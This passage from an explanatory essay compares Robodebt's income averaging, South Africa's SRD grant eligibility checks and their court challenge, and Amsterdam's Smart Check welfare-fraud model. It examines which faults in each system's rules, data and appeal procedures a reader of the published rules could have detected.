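In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

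In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal. It found that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. It cleared four other people. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

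Recipients had much less information than the lawyers. Their letters gave an income figure and a period, and the later debt notices did not explain the calculation. Even so, by December 2016, three months after the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister about the errors that averaging caused. The formula's simplicity probably helped, since outsiders would have found it much harder to work out how a neural network calculated debts.

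Many recipients also won their cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous decisions by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing such decisions when they reach significant conclusions of law. It also recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms.

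The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In 2020 it reduced all averaged debts to zero and settled a class action.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for working-age adults with no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with little or none. Since April 2022, published regulations have set out who qualifies. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judgment on the grant, quotes the main provisions as they stood in 2024:

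- The applicant must have "insufficient means", defined as not receiving income or financial support, with a threshold of R624 a month.
- The social security agency, SASSA, may check this against government databases and with the applicant's bank.
- People must apply online.
- An unsuccessful applicant may appeal within 90 days but may not submit new evidence.

Anyone could read these rules, and campaigners challenged one of them. The April 2022 regulations had lowered the threshold from R595 to R350. Two months later the Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court over the change, and the government settled by raising the threshold to R624.

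But the regulations did not say what counted as income, and in practice the bank check counted every deposit. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) notes that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money received for someone else. If a neighbour without a bank account had R700 paid into an applicant's account, the applicant would be R76 over the threshold and lose that month's grant. An applicant who read only the regulations would not have expected this, just as a reader of an ordinary "unordered" rule set cannot see how the software ranks conflicting rules.

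The database check failed for a different reason. Both sides accepted that the state's tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records were unreliable because officials did not update them regularly. A former student could be refused because the student aid database still listed them. The government argued that applicants should correct their own entries. Twala called this absurd because the databases belong to the government. The bar on new evidence made the problem worse because applicants could not show on appeal that an entry was out of date.

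The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is hard to determine. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but several rules changed at once, including the threshold. The campaigners cited a 2021 estimate by SALDRU, a South African research unit, that the system falsely rejected about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. SALDRU expected this many because the grant system relied on unemployment data more than a year old, while people often moved in and out of work. The estimate predates the 2022 regulations. In March 2023 the agency approved 8.3 million of 14 million applications, while the government estimated that about 18.3 million people had incomes below the threshold.

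In January 2025 Twala declared the database checks, the bank checks, online-only applications and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. Twala also struck down the R624 threshold and the R370 amount, and ordered the government to plan increases in both. Twala accepted that public money needs safeguards against fraud, but concluded that the government was using these to exclude eligible people and save money. The government denied this, though it had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

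The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. As Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa*, counsel for the social development department and SASSA argued that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" because about 15 million people were in the system. Counsel accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude applicants but said that they could appeal and have their information corrected. The Treasury estimated that the increases the campaigners wanted would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year.

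The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028, and about 8 million people receive it. When the case was heard, the threshold was still R624 and SASSA was still checking applicants' bank accounts every month.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures by testing its system, Smart Check, before relying on it. The system estimated whether a welfare application contained mistakes that an investigator should look into. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. A flag did not automatically lead to a refusal, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

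The model was an explainable boosting machine, the type of readable model that came close to a black box in Xu and colleagues' medical tests. It used 15 features, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city described the system in the Dutch government's algorithm register. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for documents, code and data in January 2023, the city complied at once.

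Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Amsterdam's model. The city first ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
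| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. The gap on that measure was four points, compared with 18 points for the false positive rate in the third row. The gaps differ because, on these figures, about 60% of non-Dutch applications but only 47% of Dutch ones counted as worth investigating, which left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants for the model to flag wrongly. If the staff who judged the cases were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the city's chosen measure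 would understate the harm to them.

People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city retrained the model with different weights on past cases. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the others. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. However, the gap in the last row of the table grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

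From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias was now reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem was nearly the same as when caseworkers worked without the model. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the system.

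Lighthouse Reports found the rise in investigations easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that need investigating and 35% of the rest. If half of all applications need investigating, 63% of its flags are correct, but if only 7% need it, 11% are correct. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved this problem. The bias may have reversed because the new weights were fitted to old cases and did not suit new applicants, or three months of applications may be too few to measure differences between groups precisely.

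Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the differences did not change the main findings.

### Which faults a reader could have seen

| | Robodebt | South African grant | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Written by officials | Written by officials | Learned from past investigations |
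| Who could read it | Officials | Anyone could read the regulations, but not how the bank check counted income | City staff, and journalists on request |
| Fault in the rule | Spread yearly income evenly | Counted any deposit as income | Cut-off too low, uneven errors |
| Fault in the data | Employers' dates did not match the time worked | Outdated databases | Subjective labels, unrepresentative cases |
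| Burden of proof | On recipients, for up to five years back | On applicants, to correct state records | Mainly on investigators |
| Appeal | Wins did not change the rule | No new evidence allowed | Little at issue, because a flag only led to a check |

Reading the rules helped most when the fault was in the rule itself. Anyone who knew that benefits depended on fortnightly income could see why dividing by 26 was wrong. A reader of the South African regulations could compare the R624 threshold with the official food poverty line, which was R760 in 2023. The treatment of deposits was as easy to understand, but only for someone who knew how the agency ran the bank check.

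Readers could not have told from Smart Check's curves which group would receive more wrongful flags. When the city counted those flags, the corrected model seemed nearly even between Western and non-Western applicants on old applications but biased against Dutch applicants on new ones, though its formula had not changed.

People also can't see faults in the data by reading a rule. South Africans could learn from the regulations which kind of records SASSA would check, but not how old those records were. SASSA could have estimated the share of wrong refusals by having staff investigate 500 chosen at random. If 35% proved wrong, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, precise enough to show that the check was unfit for use.

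The burden of proof and the right of appeal appear in the procedure around a formula, so a reader has to look at both the formula and the procedure. By default, Robodebt's procedure averaged the income of people who did not reply. Officials who knew that only 40% of people had responded in the pilots could have predicted that most debts would come from that default. The South African ban on new evidence was in the published text. In Australia, people had the right to appeal, and the failure lay in what the department did after it lost, which no published formula would have shown.

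Amsterdam, whose model was the hardest of the three to work through by hand, stopped the fastest, within three months of its pilot. Five years passed between the lawyers' warning about averaging and the end of Robodebt. South Africa's regulations have been public since April 2022, and the dispute over them is still in court. Amsterdam also had the least to lose, because it was giving up an experiment whose results it had agreed in advance to measure. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, and the South African Treasury faces a bill of billions of rands if it loses the case.
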